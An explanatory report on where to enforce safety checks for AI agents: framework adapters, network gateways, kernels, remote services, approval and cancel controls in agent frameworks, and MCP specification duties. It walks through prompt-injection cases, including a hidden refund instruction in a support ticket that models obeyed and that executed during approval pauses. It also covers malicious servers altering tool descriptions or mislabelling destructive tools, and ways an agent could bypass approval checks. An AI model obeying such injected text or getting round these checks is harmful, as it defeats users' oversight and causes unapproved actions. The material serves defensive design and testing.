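A company may run agents built on several frameworks, each with its own hooks. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a single check across all the frameworks. Small adapters convert every pending action, whether a tap on a phone screen or a call to an API, into a record with the same fields, including the agent, the type of action, the target and the content. A shared enforcement point compares the record with the policy before the action takes effect.

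The shared check keeps a record that no single framework has. In one of the paper's examples, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the result into a budget report, and a sales agent mails the report to a customer, though each step looks ordinary on its own. OpenAgentFlow records sensitive values when its own adapters observe them, so it can recognise a value later without relying on the sending agent to say where it came from.

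On 1,220 cases derived from AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. In 98 traced runs on Android, it made the right decision 92.86% of the time. These rates are good, but about one in 30 unsafe actions got through on the larger test, so OpenAgentFlow's decisions reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety.

The design could guarantee that every action passes the check, but Chen and colleagues limit that guarantee to actions that go through their adapters. It doesn't cover an application that acts by another path, or a new tool until somebody writes an adapter for it. The common format makes one policy usable across many frameworks, but another layer has to block actions that bypass the adapters.

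### Gateways and the end-to-end argument

A gateway runs outside the agent's process, and often on another machine, so the agent usually cannot alter it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the network the natural place to enforce rules for agents. It proposes giving each agent a "sidecar", a separate component that handles every outside action and every message to another agent. The sidecar allows, redacts or denies each one, or asks the user. A control plane that the agents cannot reach sends the sidecars their rules.

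By default, an agent in this design cannot contact anyone. To send data, it needs a capability, which is an unforgeable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a "semantic engine" handles those that depend on context, such as medical details that belong in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. The paper presents this as a reference design and reports no measurements.

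Tran and colleagues defend the placement with the end-to-end argument, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Either disk, either computer's memory or the network can damage the file. A network that delivers every packet perfectly prevents only the network damage, so the programs at the two ends still have to compare a checksum of the whole file. Once they do, they no longer need a perfect network for correctness, although a reliable one saves retries. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argue more generally that when only the applications at the ends have the knowledge to perform a function completely and correctly, the network cannot provide it by itself, though a partial version in the network may still improve performance.

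This seems to count against enforcement in the network. Tran and colleagues reply that the argument depends on whether the endpoint can do the whole job. For outgoing data, they say, the endpoint is the agent, and an agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks. But a control outside the agent observes every outgoing flow and does the whole job itself.

They are right that the agent cannot police itself. The rest of the argument is weaker, because "the agent" combines the model with the application around it. The editor's permission dialog is ordinary code that injected instructions in a web page do not rewrite. The mail provider is an endpoint too. The end-to-end argument supports enforcing the mail promise in the dialog, which receives the user's click, and at the provider, which handles every message from the account.

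The network also leaves some work to be done elsewhere. Tran and colleagues say that fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. The semantic engine is supposed to handle that, but they acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies to it. By the standard of the 1984 paper, the network provides a partial version of the function.

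Another passage in the 1984 paper supports their conclusion better than the one they rely on. Saltzer, Reed and Clark accept that a network might automatically encrypt everything that enters it, to guard against a program that deliberately leaks information. In that case the designer wants to contain an endpoint and cannot assume it will cooperate. A requirement that an agent send data only to destinations on a list is of the same kind, and a gateway can guarantee it.

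A gateway can guarantee a safety property only if all the agent's traffic passes through it. In the mail example the servers are local, so a gateway on the network receives only an encrypted connection to the mail provider, not the tool call. The proposed sidecar would also intercept file access and tool calls, but it would depend on the framework or the operating system to route those steps to it.

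### The operating system and the semantic gap

A program needs a system call to write a file or open a network connection. The operating system's kernel can refuse the call, and an ordinary program cannot alter the kernel unless it exploits a flaw or has administrator rights. The kernel can therefore guarantee that a process, and any process it starts, writes only inside one folder or connects only to certain addresses. This guarantee also covers shell commands and scripts, which framework hooks tend to miss.

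Much less of the step's meaning is visible at the system call. In the editor, the mail is a message to a named colleague that the user approved a moment ago, but at the system call it is a process sending encrypted bytes to the mail provider's address. If the same process mails a private key to an attacker from the same account, it makes the same kinds of system calls. This is called the semantic gap. A check at a lower layer covers more routes but is based on less information.

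A designer can use a coarser rule, such as blocking all connections to the mail provider. This is easy to guarantee, but it also blocks approved mail. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can recover the message but not whether the user approved it, and the proxy can then read everything. The remaining option is to change the kernel's interface so that programs send it whole tool calls.

Son built an operating system, Anima OS, on that last principle. Agents run in a WebAssembly sandbox, a restricted virtual machine, and can affect anything outside it only through functions the kernel provides. For each MCP tool call, the kernel checks the format, the agent's trust level, the call rate, known attack patterns and a set of fixed policies. It also gives the call to a small language model and compares the probabilities of the answers "Safe" and "Dangerous". If the model is unavailable, the kernel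 denies every call.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that the kernel mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim and lists 59 paths, of which 43 pass through the gateway. Ten of the others reach nothing that needs protection, but six, including `fetch` and `send_msg`, reach something that does. Ordinary programs on the system can make those six calls, but code inside the sandbox cannot. Son wrote the kernel and still overstated its coverage at first, so claims of complete mediation call for caution.

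Son then tested the decisions on 101 tool calls that he had labelled himself, 37 of them dangerous. The full system stopped 30 of the 37 and wrongly stopped 9 of the 64 harmless calls. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 dangerous calls, and the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. One of the dangerous calls that the full system missed hid every file in a web server's folder by renaming it. The model had treated the call as a harmless loop.

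Son concludes that semantic checks belong in the kernel, but the results support only the narrower conclusion that running a check there makes it much harder to skip or alter. Moving the check does not make the model's judgement more accurate. The language model misses 7 of 37 dangerous calls, so it can reduce risk but cannot guarantee safety, wherever it runs. The design also adds to the code that everyone has to trust. The kernel has about 194,000 lines, and it loads the model file without checking a signature.

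Classification also slows the system significantly. The fixed checks and the audit record take about 11 microseconds per call, whereas one classification takes about 358 milliseconds in the faster of the two set-ups Son measured. All agents share one model, so the whole system can classify only about 2.8 calls per second.

### The remote service and the confused deputy

The mail provider issues the credential and checks it on every request. Every email from the account passes through the provider's servers, whichever program asked to send it, and the agent cannot alter those servers. The provider can see the full message and its recipients, so it has much of the information that the operating system lacks. It can guarantee that no one can send mail with a read-only credential. If it offers the setting, it can also guarantee that the account sends mail only to addresses within the company.

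OpenAI's guide recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For example, a payment service should enforce the spending threshold, and a code repository should block unsafe changes. The guide also recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover one task and one service. Expiry matters because stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel a credential that another service has already received.

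The provider does not know why an agent makes a request. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and tries to renew an expiring subscription to document-signing software so that its work can continue. If the vendor and the amount are within the rules, a payment service that checks only those two things will accept the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

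Norm Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in its own system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records. The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, and it had no way to specify whose permission a write should use.

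The mail server in the editor is in the same position. It holds a credential for the programmer's account and acts on requests that may come from the programmer or from a web page. Without stealing the credential, an attacker can get a program that has it to make the request, and the provider's check will succeed because the credential is valid.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability identifies the file and carries the user's permission to write to it, so the compiler never has to use its own broader rights. The equivalent for mail would be permission to send one particular message, whereas ordinary mail credentials usually allow any message from the account.

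Whether an agent can bypass a check depends on which component holds the credential. If the agent can read the mail credential from a configuration file, it can write its own mail program and avoid even a perfect check in the editor. When only the component that performs the check holds the credential, all mail sent from that account has to pass the check.

### Placing the mail check

| Layer | Can guarantee | Can only make less likely | Not visible there |
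|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and instructions | Nothing | Obedience to injected text | How other software carries out a call |
| Provider's servers | Exact rules about accounts and text, while nobody else has the weights | Harmful text that a classifier must recognise | The user's click and local effects |
| Framework hooks | Approval for calls through its own dispatcher, if its process and settings are protected | The same effect through a shell or a server | What a server does after the call |
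| Gateway | No traffic to unlisted destinations, if all traffic must pass through it | Oversharing with an approved destination | Local calls, and approvals nobody forwards to it |
| Operating system | Limits on a process's files and connections | Misuse of a permitted connection | Encrypted content, purpose and consent |
| Remote service | Limits on what each credential can do | Misuse of a valid credential | Why the request was made, and activity in other accounts |

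No single row covers "no mail without approval", because the framework handles approval and the mail provider controls every way to send mail from the account.

A designer can close this gap by moving the mail credential into a small sending program that runs under its own user account on the programmer's machine. This program holds the only mail credential on the machine. The agent can submit a message to it but cannot read its memory or files. The program shows the complete message in its own dialog, adds it to the approved list when the user clicks, and sends exactly that text. The program therefore has access to both the message and the click, and the agent cannot alter the check or send from the mail account without passing it. The program could also be short enough for someone to read in full, unlike an editor.

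The guarantee depends on the operating system keeping the two user accounts apart and on the mail provider accepting no other credential that the agent can reach, so it relies on three layers. It also assumes that the agent cannot click the button. An agent that reads the screen and controls the mouse could approve its own mail, so for such an agent the dialog has to appear elsewhere, such as on the user's phone.

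## Checking that approval, cancel and timeout controls hold

A framework can guarantee approval only for the actions it holds back while the user decides. Most frameworks include a function that pauses a run for approval, a way to cancel the run and a timeout, and developers tend to assume that these controls work as their names suggest. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested them in six open-source frameworks, and each framework failed at least one test.

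### Four clauses and a test without a model

Khan writes the promise that these controls imply as four clauses:

1. Between a pause for approval and the decision, no gated effect of the run executes.
2. A rejected effect never executes.
3. When a run resumes, each effect executes at most once.
4. Once the caller learns that a run has stopped, through cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run lands.

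A mail "executes" when the tool hands it over for delivery. All four clauses are safety properties, so a framework that holds an approved mail forever satisfies them.

The controls are ordinary code, so testing them requires no language model. Khan wrote probes, which are tiny workflows made of plain functions. In them, each fake tool logs a line when a real tool would commit its effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, so every probe has a yes-or-no result. In OpenAI's framework, where one step is one turn of the model, a script supplies the turn. The results were identical in at least three separate environments. Probes like these can show that a failure exists and how it happens, but not how often it happens in practice.

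### The sibling leak

Frameworks save time by running independent branches of a task in parallel. If one branch stops to ask for approval, the others may carry on, and one of them may send or delete something before the user has answered. Khan calls this a sibling leak. He demonstrated it with a real web request in LangGraph, a framework that runs all ready branches together in a unit called a superstep.

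| Moment | Branch that needs approval | Parallel branch |
|---|---|---|
| Superstep starts | Runs up to the approval request | Starts a web request |
| During the superstep | Suspends itself | The request reaches the server |
| Superstep ends | LangGraph returns the question to the calling program | Already finished |
| 512 ms after the request arrived | A script, playing the user, rejects | Nothing is left to stop |

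The user could not have prevented this by responding faster, because in every failing run the parallel effect was complete before the framework returned control to the program that asks the user. Khan also tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, 20 times each, and the effect occurred during the pause every time.

The leak appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval gate before execution. The sixth, CrewAI, collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so Khan excludes it from this count.

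To rule out a quirk of his own probes, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval gate each. All 577 effects in the same superstep as the pause ran during the pause. All 331 parallel effects due in later supersteps waited, as did all 363 effects behind the gate. A developer independently reached the same result in MSJavaScript's forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*. While one branch waited on an interrupt, an unrelated branch ran its first step but not its second.

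The 363 effects that waited support the promise about mail. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the same behaviour in the JavaScript version of its framework, where a tool call that needs approval does not execute without a decision. The effects that escaped in Khan's tests came from calls that needed no approval themselves but were made alongside one that did. If the editor's vendor attaches approval to `send_mail` itself, the mail should wait. The broader promise that nothing happens while the user decides does not hold. If the assistant proposes in one turn to mail the summary and delete the draft, and only the mail needs approval, the draft is deleted whatever the user answers.

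### Results by framework

| Framework and version | Parallel effect runs during the pause | Effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from blocking tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even from asynchronous tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, from blocking tools | No |
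| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from blocking tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from blocking tools | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No gate before execution | No result | Yes | After the deadline, but before the caller gets the error |

#### Repeated effects on resume

When the user answers an approval request, LangGraph reruns the interrupted node, a single function in the workflow, from its first line, so any effect before the request happens twice. The other three designs with a gate record completed work and don't repeat it.

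LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, documents this behaviour and advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. On the company's forum, a reply to Anthony's *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls the behaviour "the contract" and recommends splitting the node in two or storing a marker that the work is done.

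Neither remedy fully covers a crash. LangChain says LangGraph's "sync" mode saves all changes before the next step starts. Khan reported a bug in this mode, where LangGraph hands a finished task's results and the next checkpoint to a pool of threads that can write them in either order. After a crash at the same point, one machine recovered correctly and another repeated the effect. Several developers reproduced the duplicate, and three proposed code changes would enforce a set order.

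Even a correct framework cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once if the program crashes. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a program and a remote service cannot record an action in a single transaction, so the program can always crash between performing an action and recording it. The solution recommended in the slides is to give each action a stable identifier that the service stores. After a restart, the program checks whether the service has the identifier and repeats the action only if it doesn't.

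#### Effects after a cancellation or timeout

Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it waits, but it cannot safely kill a thread, and frameworks usually run blocking tools on worker threads. In all five Python frameworks, the caller received confirmation of the cancellation while the blocking tool kept running and produced its effect. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, asynchronous tools also kept running, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its object for a pending result. Rewriting an asynchronous Python tool as a blocking one can therefore break a working cancel button, even if the cancellation code doesn't change.

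Timeouts varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run in the tested releases, and when the surrounding program imposed a deadline, effects still occurred after it. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the overdue work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's framework rejects its timeout setting on a synchronous tool. This is the best of the failures because the developer learns about the limit while building the agent.

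LlamaIndex passed the timeout probe, but a user has reported a workflow handler that ran to completion after a cancellation or a timeout. Passing the probe in one small workflow therefore does not show that the timeout works in every other configuration.

Developers who hear of these problems often suggest a workflow engine such as Temporal, which records each completed activity and reuses the result on resume. When Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, it did not repeat effects, but parallel effects still ran while approval was pending, and effects still occurred after timeouts and some cancellations. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation. A tool that regularly reported its progress to Temporal did receive the cancellation and stopped.

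### How often the leak happens

A leak can happen only when the model puts a consequential call in the same turn as at least one other call. Khan tested several models on ten tasks he had written, with 100 runs per task. Each task offered one consequential tool and two that only read data. Among runs that called the consequential tool, GPT-4o combined it with another call in the same turn in 14%, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did.

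The rates behind these averages varied widely by task. GPT-4o's rate was 75% on one clean-up task. The results also depended on which service Khan used to access a model. Through a shared routing service, Llama almost never grouped calls, even harmless ones, but through another provider it made the risky plan in 57 of the 63 clean-up runs in which it called the consequential tool.

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to trigger the leak. Of 1,200 runs, 215 leaked: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The leak occurred in every run where the model made the risky plan.

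The 215 runs measure how often models made the risky plan in a workflow where every such plan leaks. They don't give a failure rate for deployed agents, because Khan chose the tasks and his test workflow put the consequential action on the branch beside the approval request. The random workflows suggest that if the approval had been on the action itself, the action would have waited and only the two lookups would have run.

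On tasks that Khan did not write, the risky plan was rare. He recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The model made a consequential call in 71 of them and never combined one with a harmless lookup. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then write one step at a time, though GPT-4o put two or more writes into the same turn in 9 of its 52 cases. Khan calls the gap latent because current models mostly avoid triggering it.

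Habits are weak protection, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs with two consequential steps each, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both steps in the same turn in all 500 runs. Of 165 τ-bench tasks, 60 need at least two consequential writes, so such jobs aren't unusual. An attacker can also ask for the risky plan. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Claude did so in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 runs where any of the four tested models followed the instruction, the refund went through during the approval pause.

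Khan also found 13 public reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six are about work being repeated after a resume, two are about cancellation, and five are about several approval requests pending at once. None of those five describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a user who rejects one action has little reason to check whether another went ahead.

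### SoundGate

A framework could close the leak by never running an effect alongside a pending approval, though this would make it somewhat slower. Khan argues that if effects still run in parallel, the only way to prevent the leak is a component outside the step's own schedule that holds each effect until the approval decision. A framework could build this in, but Khan built it as a separate monitoring program, SoundGate, so that it works with any framework, whatever the maintainers decide.

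A wrapper of about 22 lines around each tool submits every effect to SoundGate before performing it. The submission contains the run, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If the user has rejected it, refuse.
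4. If it needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper carries out an effect only after the gate releases it, and treats an unreachable gate as a refusal. The framework's branches still run in parallel, but no effect can leave the wrapper before the gate has decided on it. Khan also repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, and none leaked. SoundGate blocked every other violation he had measured, in all six frameworks.

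SoundGate never receives the content of an effect, so an approval covers only what the key identifies. Khan's integrations use keys that the developer names, such as `refund:` followed by an order number. If the summary mail had a key like that, a hook could change the text after the user approves it, and the wrapper would still send it. A hash of the complete message would better fit the strict reading of the mail promise, but SoundGate would then refuse a second identical message in the same run. A mail can also be lost if the wrapper crashes between the release and the sending, because SoundGate treats the retry as a duplicate. This still satisfies the third clause, which only forbids repetition.

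#### What the proofs cover

Two proof tools, Verus and TLAPS, established SoundGate's four properties for a model of its decision logic. The TLAPS proofs cover any number of runs and effects. A third tool, TLC, searched up to 74.8 million states of the model and found no violation.

The evidence for the Rust program itself comes from testing. The program gave the same answers as the model in 12 million random operations, and a tool called Loom tried every possible interleaving of two threads in three small scenarios. The work exposed two bugs, one of which could release the same effect twice. The proofs do not cover the network code, the standard library or the wrapper.

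#### Cost and complete mediation

SoundGate adds little delay. On 20 τ-bench retail episodes with instant approval, it added a median of 1.1 ms per write and refused none of the 20 legitimate writes. If it saves each decision to disk before responding, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 ms, which is far less time than a person takes to read a dialog.

Finding every tool that needs the wrapper is harder. The guarantee depends on complete mediation, so a tool that the developer forgot to wrap acts without approval. Khan therefore tested SoundGate with the Linux kernel also blocking every network destination except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which someone will notice. Blocking effects through files, local sockets and shared memory requires further kernel restrictions, which he tested separately.

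These confined tests used harmless local stand-ins for real effects. A real mail tool that can reach only the gate could not contact the mail provider, even after a release, so the deployment needs something outside the confinement to send the mail. The small sending program that holds the mail credential could do this.

### Did the frameworks promise this?

One objection is that no framework promised to freeze parallel work, and that developers who run branches in parallel should expect them to continue. Khan accepts that nobody wrote the four clauses into a specification, and lets maintainers decide which gaps are bugs. But he replies that the names and documentation lead users to assume more than they get. Someone who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait, and isn't thinking about how a scheduler groups branches.

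The vendors' wording gives some support to both sides. LangChain describes interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole graph stops. OpenAI writes in one guide that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". But its JavaScript documentation puts the pause "at the end of that turn", which could mean that other calls in the turn finish first. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, which covers a framework outside the six, is clearer. In its example, deleting a file needs approval and reading one happens immediately.

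The objection is strongest where the vendor documents the behaviour, as LangChain does for repeated nodes. It also partly applies to the sibling probes, because the first clause covers "gated" effects and the siblings had no gate of their own. Still, experienced users do assume that an interrupt stops the whole run. In MSJavaScript's thread, the first person to reply said that nothing else in a run can continue during an interrupt, and only a later test revealed the exception. Anyone relying on the control needs to know what the code does, regardless of who is to blame for the misunderstanding.

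Maintainers have fixed parts of the problem. LangGraph's developers merged a partial fix for interrupts and closed three bugs with parallel interrupts in January 2026. A maintainer also filed an issue about a node with two pending interrupts running again after only one was answered, and it was still open in July. Later releases look much the same. The forum test of parallel branches used LangGraph 1.2.9. LangChain's documentation for version 1.2.12 still describes nodes restarting on resume and does not mention parallel effects during a pause. The release notes for OpenAI's framework in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.18.0* list no change to approvals or cancellation.

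In Strands Agents, either a tool or a hook can pause the agent. According to an older version of the documentation, hooks could do so only before an individual tool call, but in a newer version they can also do so on an event called `BeforeToolsEvent`. If that event fires before any tool in the turn starts, as its name suggests, a developer can hold the whole turn.

### A checklist for your own framework

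Most of these checks need only a fake mail tool that waits five seconds and then appends the time and the message to a file. A script should supply the tool calls so that the outcome does not depend on what a model plans. The framework's version and settings should match production.

1. **Parallel effect.** In a single turn, request one call that needs approval and one fake mail that doesn't. Leave the question unanswered for a minute. If the file has a new line, the pause does not cover parallel calls, and every tool with an effect needs its own gate.
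2. **Two approvals.** Request two calls that both need approval, then approve one and reject the other. Only the approved message should appear, and answering one question must not answer the other.
3. **Rejection.** Reject a call, resume the run and submit the same call again. The file should stay empty unless the user approves a new request.
4. **Resume.** Put a fake mail before the approval request in the same function, then approve. Two lines mean that the framework repeats effects. Run the test again, killing the process during the pause and restarting it.
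5. **Cancellation.** Cancel while the tool is waiting, and check the file ten seconds after the framework confirms. Test a blocking and an asynchronous version of the tool separately.
6. **Timeout.** Set a two-second limit and repeat the previous check. Note when the caller receives the error as well as whether the mail appears.
7. **Unknown tools.** Call a tool name that doesn't exist. Khan had to exclude 117 of 1,000 Llama runs because the model had invented tool names, and a framework that passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler may run them without approval.
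8. **Missing approver.** Shut down the dialog or the approval service and request a gated call. The call should fail or wait.
9. **Visible refusals.** Confirm that each refusal leaves a record. The LangChain forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* describes tests of 56 configurations, in 28 of which an exception disappeared without a trace.

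## Working out whom the promises of MCP servers and skills bind

The editor's vendor can test its own approval dialog, but other people wrote the mail server and the server that fetches pages. If the vendor tells customers that both servers comply with MCP, that claim covers only what MCP requires of the parties it names. The specification also can't prevent anything until someone writes code that follows it.

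### Must, should and silence

MCP's specification uses the capitalised keywords common to internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Some MUSTs apply only under certain conditions, such as when a server is reached over HTTP. Any behaviour that the specification doesn't address complies with it.

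*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, March 2026) counted 275 clauses in a mid-2025 version of the MCP specification. Only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional MUSTs, while 78 were conditional MUSTs and 138 used a weaker keyword. A protocol for very different agents needs some flexibility, so a low share of strict rules is not a defect in itself. But it means that two compliant products can behave very differently.

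The July 2026 Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for tools require servers to validate all inputs, implement "proper access controls", limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Mohiuddin's claim that MCP has no normative security requirements, made in an Internet-Draft (a proposal submitted to the internet's standards body), is therefore wrong as stated. Still, a tester could not easily decide whether a server's access controls are proper.

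Whom a clause binds matters as much as how strong it is. A rule for servers can prevent honest mistakes, but a malicious developer will ignore it. A rule protects the user better if it binds the host application, or a server whose operator has their own reason to comply.

| Subject | Main clause in the July 2026 revision | Party it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent | SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Host application | Whether to ask at all |
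| Tool descriptions | MUST distrust a tool's stated properties unless the server is trusted | Host application | Which servers to trust |
| Authorisation | MUST reject tokens issued for another server | Server, if it supports authorisation | Local servers, and each individual action |
| Logging | SHOULD log tool usage for audit | Host application | What to record and for how long |

### Duties that moved in July 2026

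Before July, a client and a server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could use the session to link one call to the next. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes the handshake and the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and other details, so any copy of a server can answer it. Operators of large services wanted this change, but it shifted several jobs to others.

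| Job | Before | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting one call with the next | A protocol session | The server issues an identifier, called a handle, and the model passes it back as an argument |
| Asking the user something during a call | The server sends its own request to the client | The server returns a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer |
| Recovering from a broken response | The client resumes the stream | The client sends the request again with a new ID |
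| Telling a server which folders to use | The Roots feature | Tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's configuration |
| Using a language model inside a server | The Sampling feature, which goes through the client | The server contacts a model provider directly |

Roots and Sampling are deprecated but will keep working for at least twelve months.

Handles give server authors a new check to write. A handle might identify a shopping basket or an open database transaction. The model can read handles, so an injected instruction could make it put another user's handle into a call. The Agentic AI Foundation advises servers to check on every call that the caller may use the handle, because the handle is not evidence of permission. A server that skips this check is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The specification gives the same advice, but in a passage marked as non-normative.

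The new rule for broken responses can cause the same action to happen twice. If the connection drops after a remote mail server has delivered an email, the client has to send the request again with a new ID. The server then cannot detect the repeat unless its author has added a stable identifier for each email.

The replacements for Roots and Sampling also affect enforcement. An attacker who controls the model's output also controls the tool arguments, so any limit on which folders a server can use has to be set in the server's configuration or the operating system, not in an argument. When a server contacts a model provider directly, the host application no longer handles the data the server sends there.

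The revision adds mandatory checks for clients, and the security company Akamai credits it with eliminating session hijacking and unsolicited server prompts. Akamai therefore goes too far in concluding that the revision leaves developers entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries. SecurityWeek is more precise, saying that the protocol itself does not become more vulnerable but the attack surface grows in the servers people build on the new specification.

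A product with up-to-date libraries may still use the old rules. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, clients and servers built with version 2 of the official TypeScript SDK (the code library for building them) continue to use the 2025-era protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one. A tester can find out which rules apply by checking the version number in the requests.

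### User consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user the arguments before contacting the server. It does not require a particular way of involving the user, so an editor that sends every email without a dialog still complies with MCP. If the editor's vendor promises that users will approve each email, that promise is the vendor's own, and the evidence for it has to come from tests of the editor.

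Since July, a server can also ask for confirmation in a way that suits the stateless design. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase, quoted in the announcement by Model Context Protocol, wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. For a mail server, it would work as follows:

1. The client calls `send_mail` with a recipient, a subject and a body.
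2. The server sends nothing yet. It returns a question for the user and may add a piece of data called `requestState`.
3. The editor shows the question and collects the answer.
4. The client repeats the call, including the arguments, the answer and `requestState`.
5. The server sends the mail if the answer is "accept".

The server still depends on the editor, because the answer is an ordinary field that the client fills in. The field doesn't prove that a person clicked a button, since an editor that accepts every question automatically would produce the same message.

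The server also receives the arguments twice, once in each call. If a hook changes the body between the calls and the server checks only for "accept", the server sends a mail that the user never saw. To enforce the strict mail promise, the server would have to put a hash of the complete message into `requestState`, protect it against tampering and compare it with a hash of the message in the second call. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that servers must treat the returned `requestState` as controlled by an attacker.

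The server must also record which approvals it has used, or a client could submit the same one again. If several copies of the server share the work, single-use approvals require them to share storage for this record, even though the July revision removed the need for shared storage from the protocol.

### Tool descriptions

A server can attach annotations to a tool, along with a name and a description. For example, `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite data. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that it can change things, may be destructive and reaches the outside world.

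Under MCP, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule binds the right party, because only the host application can protect the user from a server that supplies false annotations. But each client decides which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on annotations, reports that most clients trust any server that has been installed. In those clients, the exception covers every installed server, so the rule has no effect. A server could label `delete_file` as read-only, and a client that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools would run it without asking the user.

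The same post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee. It also suggests asking whether each proposed annotation is "a hint or a contract". If the annotation is useful only when it is true, the control belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

#### Missing clauses in the SDKs

Tool descriptions can also change after the user approves a server. A server that declares support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes. Yang and colleagues found that the TypeScript SDK sent these notices and the Python SDK did not. In their example, a malicious server built with the Python SDK adds hidden instructions to a tool's description. The client receives no notice, and the new text goes into the prompt.

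The omission was real, but fixing it would not stop this attacker, because whoever writes a malicious server can leave out the notice even if the SDK supports it. Also, since July, servers have sent notices only to clients that have subscribed to them.

The host application can guard against changed tool descriptions without the server's cooperation. It can store a hash of each description when the user approves the server, check the hashes whenever it fetches the tool list, and withhold any tool whose description has changed until the user approves it again. This guarantees that the model reads only approved descriptions, but not that the server's code still matches them.

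Yang and colleagues searched for such omissions in all ten official SDKs. Their tool converts each SDK into a common form that lists the function calls and the conditions under which they run. It then selects the code relevant to a clause, and a language model checks whether the code does what the clause describes. The tool reported 1,270 missing clauses, with 86% precision and 87% recall.

It classified 1,265 of them, or 99.6%, as exploitable because the omission would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message. With so few excluded, the classification barely separates security holes from harmless omissions. Many of the missing clauses were also optional, so omitting them does not necessarily violate the specification. The maintainers' responses are better evidence that some of the problems matter. Yang and colleagues submitted 26 randomly chosen reports, and maintainers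 acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority.

### Authorisation

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a standard in which an authorisation server issues an access token once the user agrees. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes these rules optional. Servers reached over HTTP SHOULD follow them. Local servers that communicate over standard input and output SHOULD NOT. They take their credentials from the environment instead. Both servers in the editor example are local, so none of the token rules bind them. The operating system has to protect the mail credential, but on Linux another process under the same user account can usually read a program's environment.

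The rules are much stricter for a remote server that supports authorisation. The client MUST specify which server it wants a token for. The server MUST reject tokens issued for any other recipient and, under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), MUST NOT pass the client's token on to another service. If a malicious page-fetching server presents a token issued for itself to the mail server, an honest mail server refuses it, however many other servers are hostile. This refusal can be guaranteed if the authorisation server ties each token to its intended recipient and the mail server checks tokens correctly.

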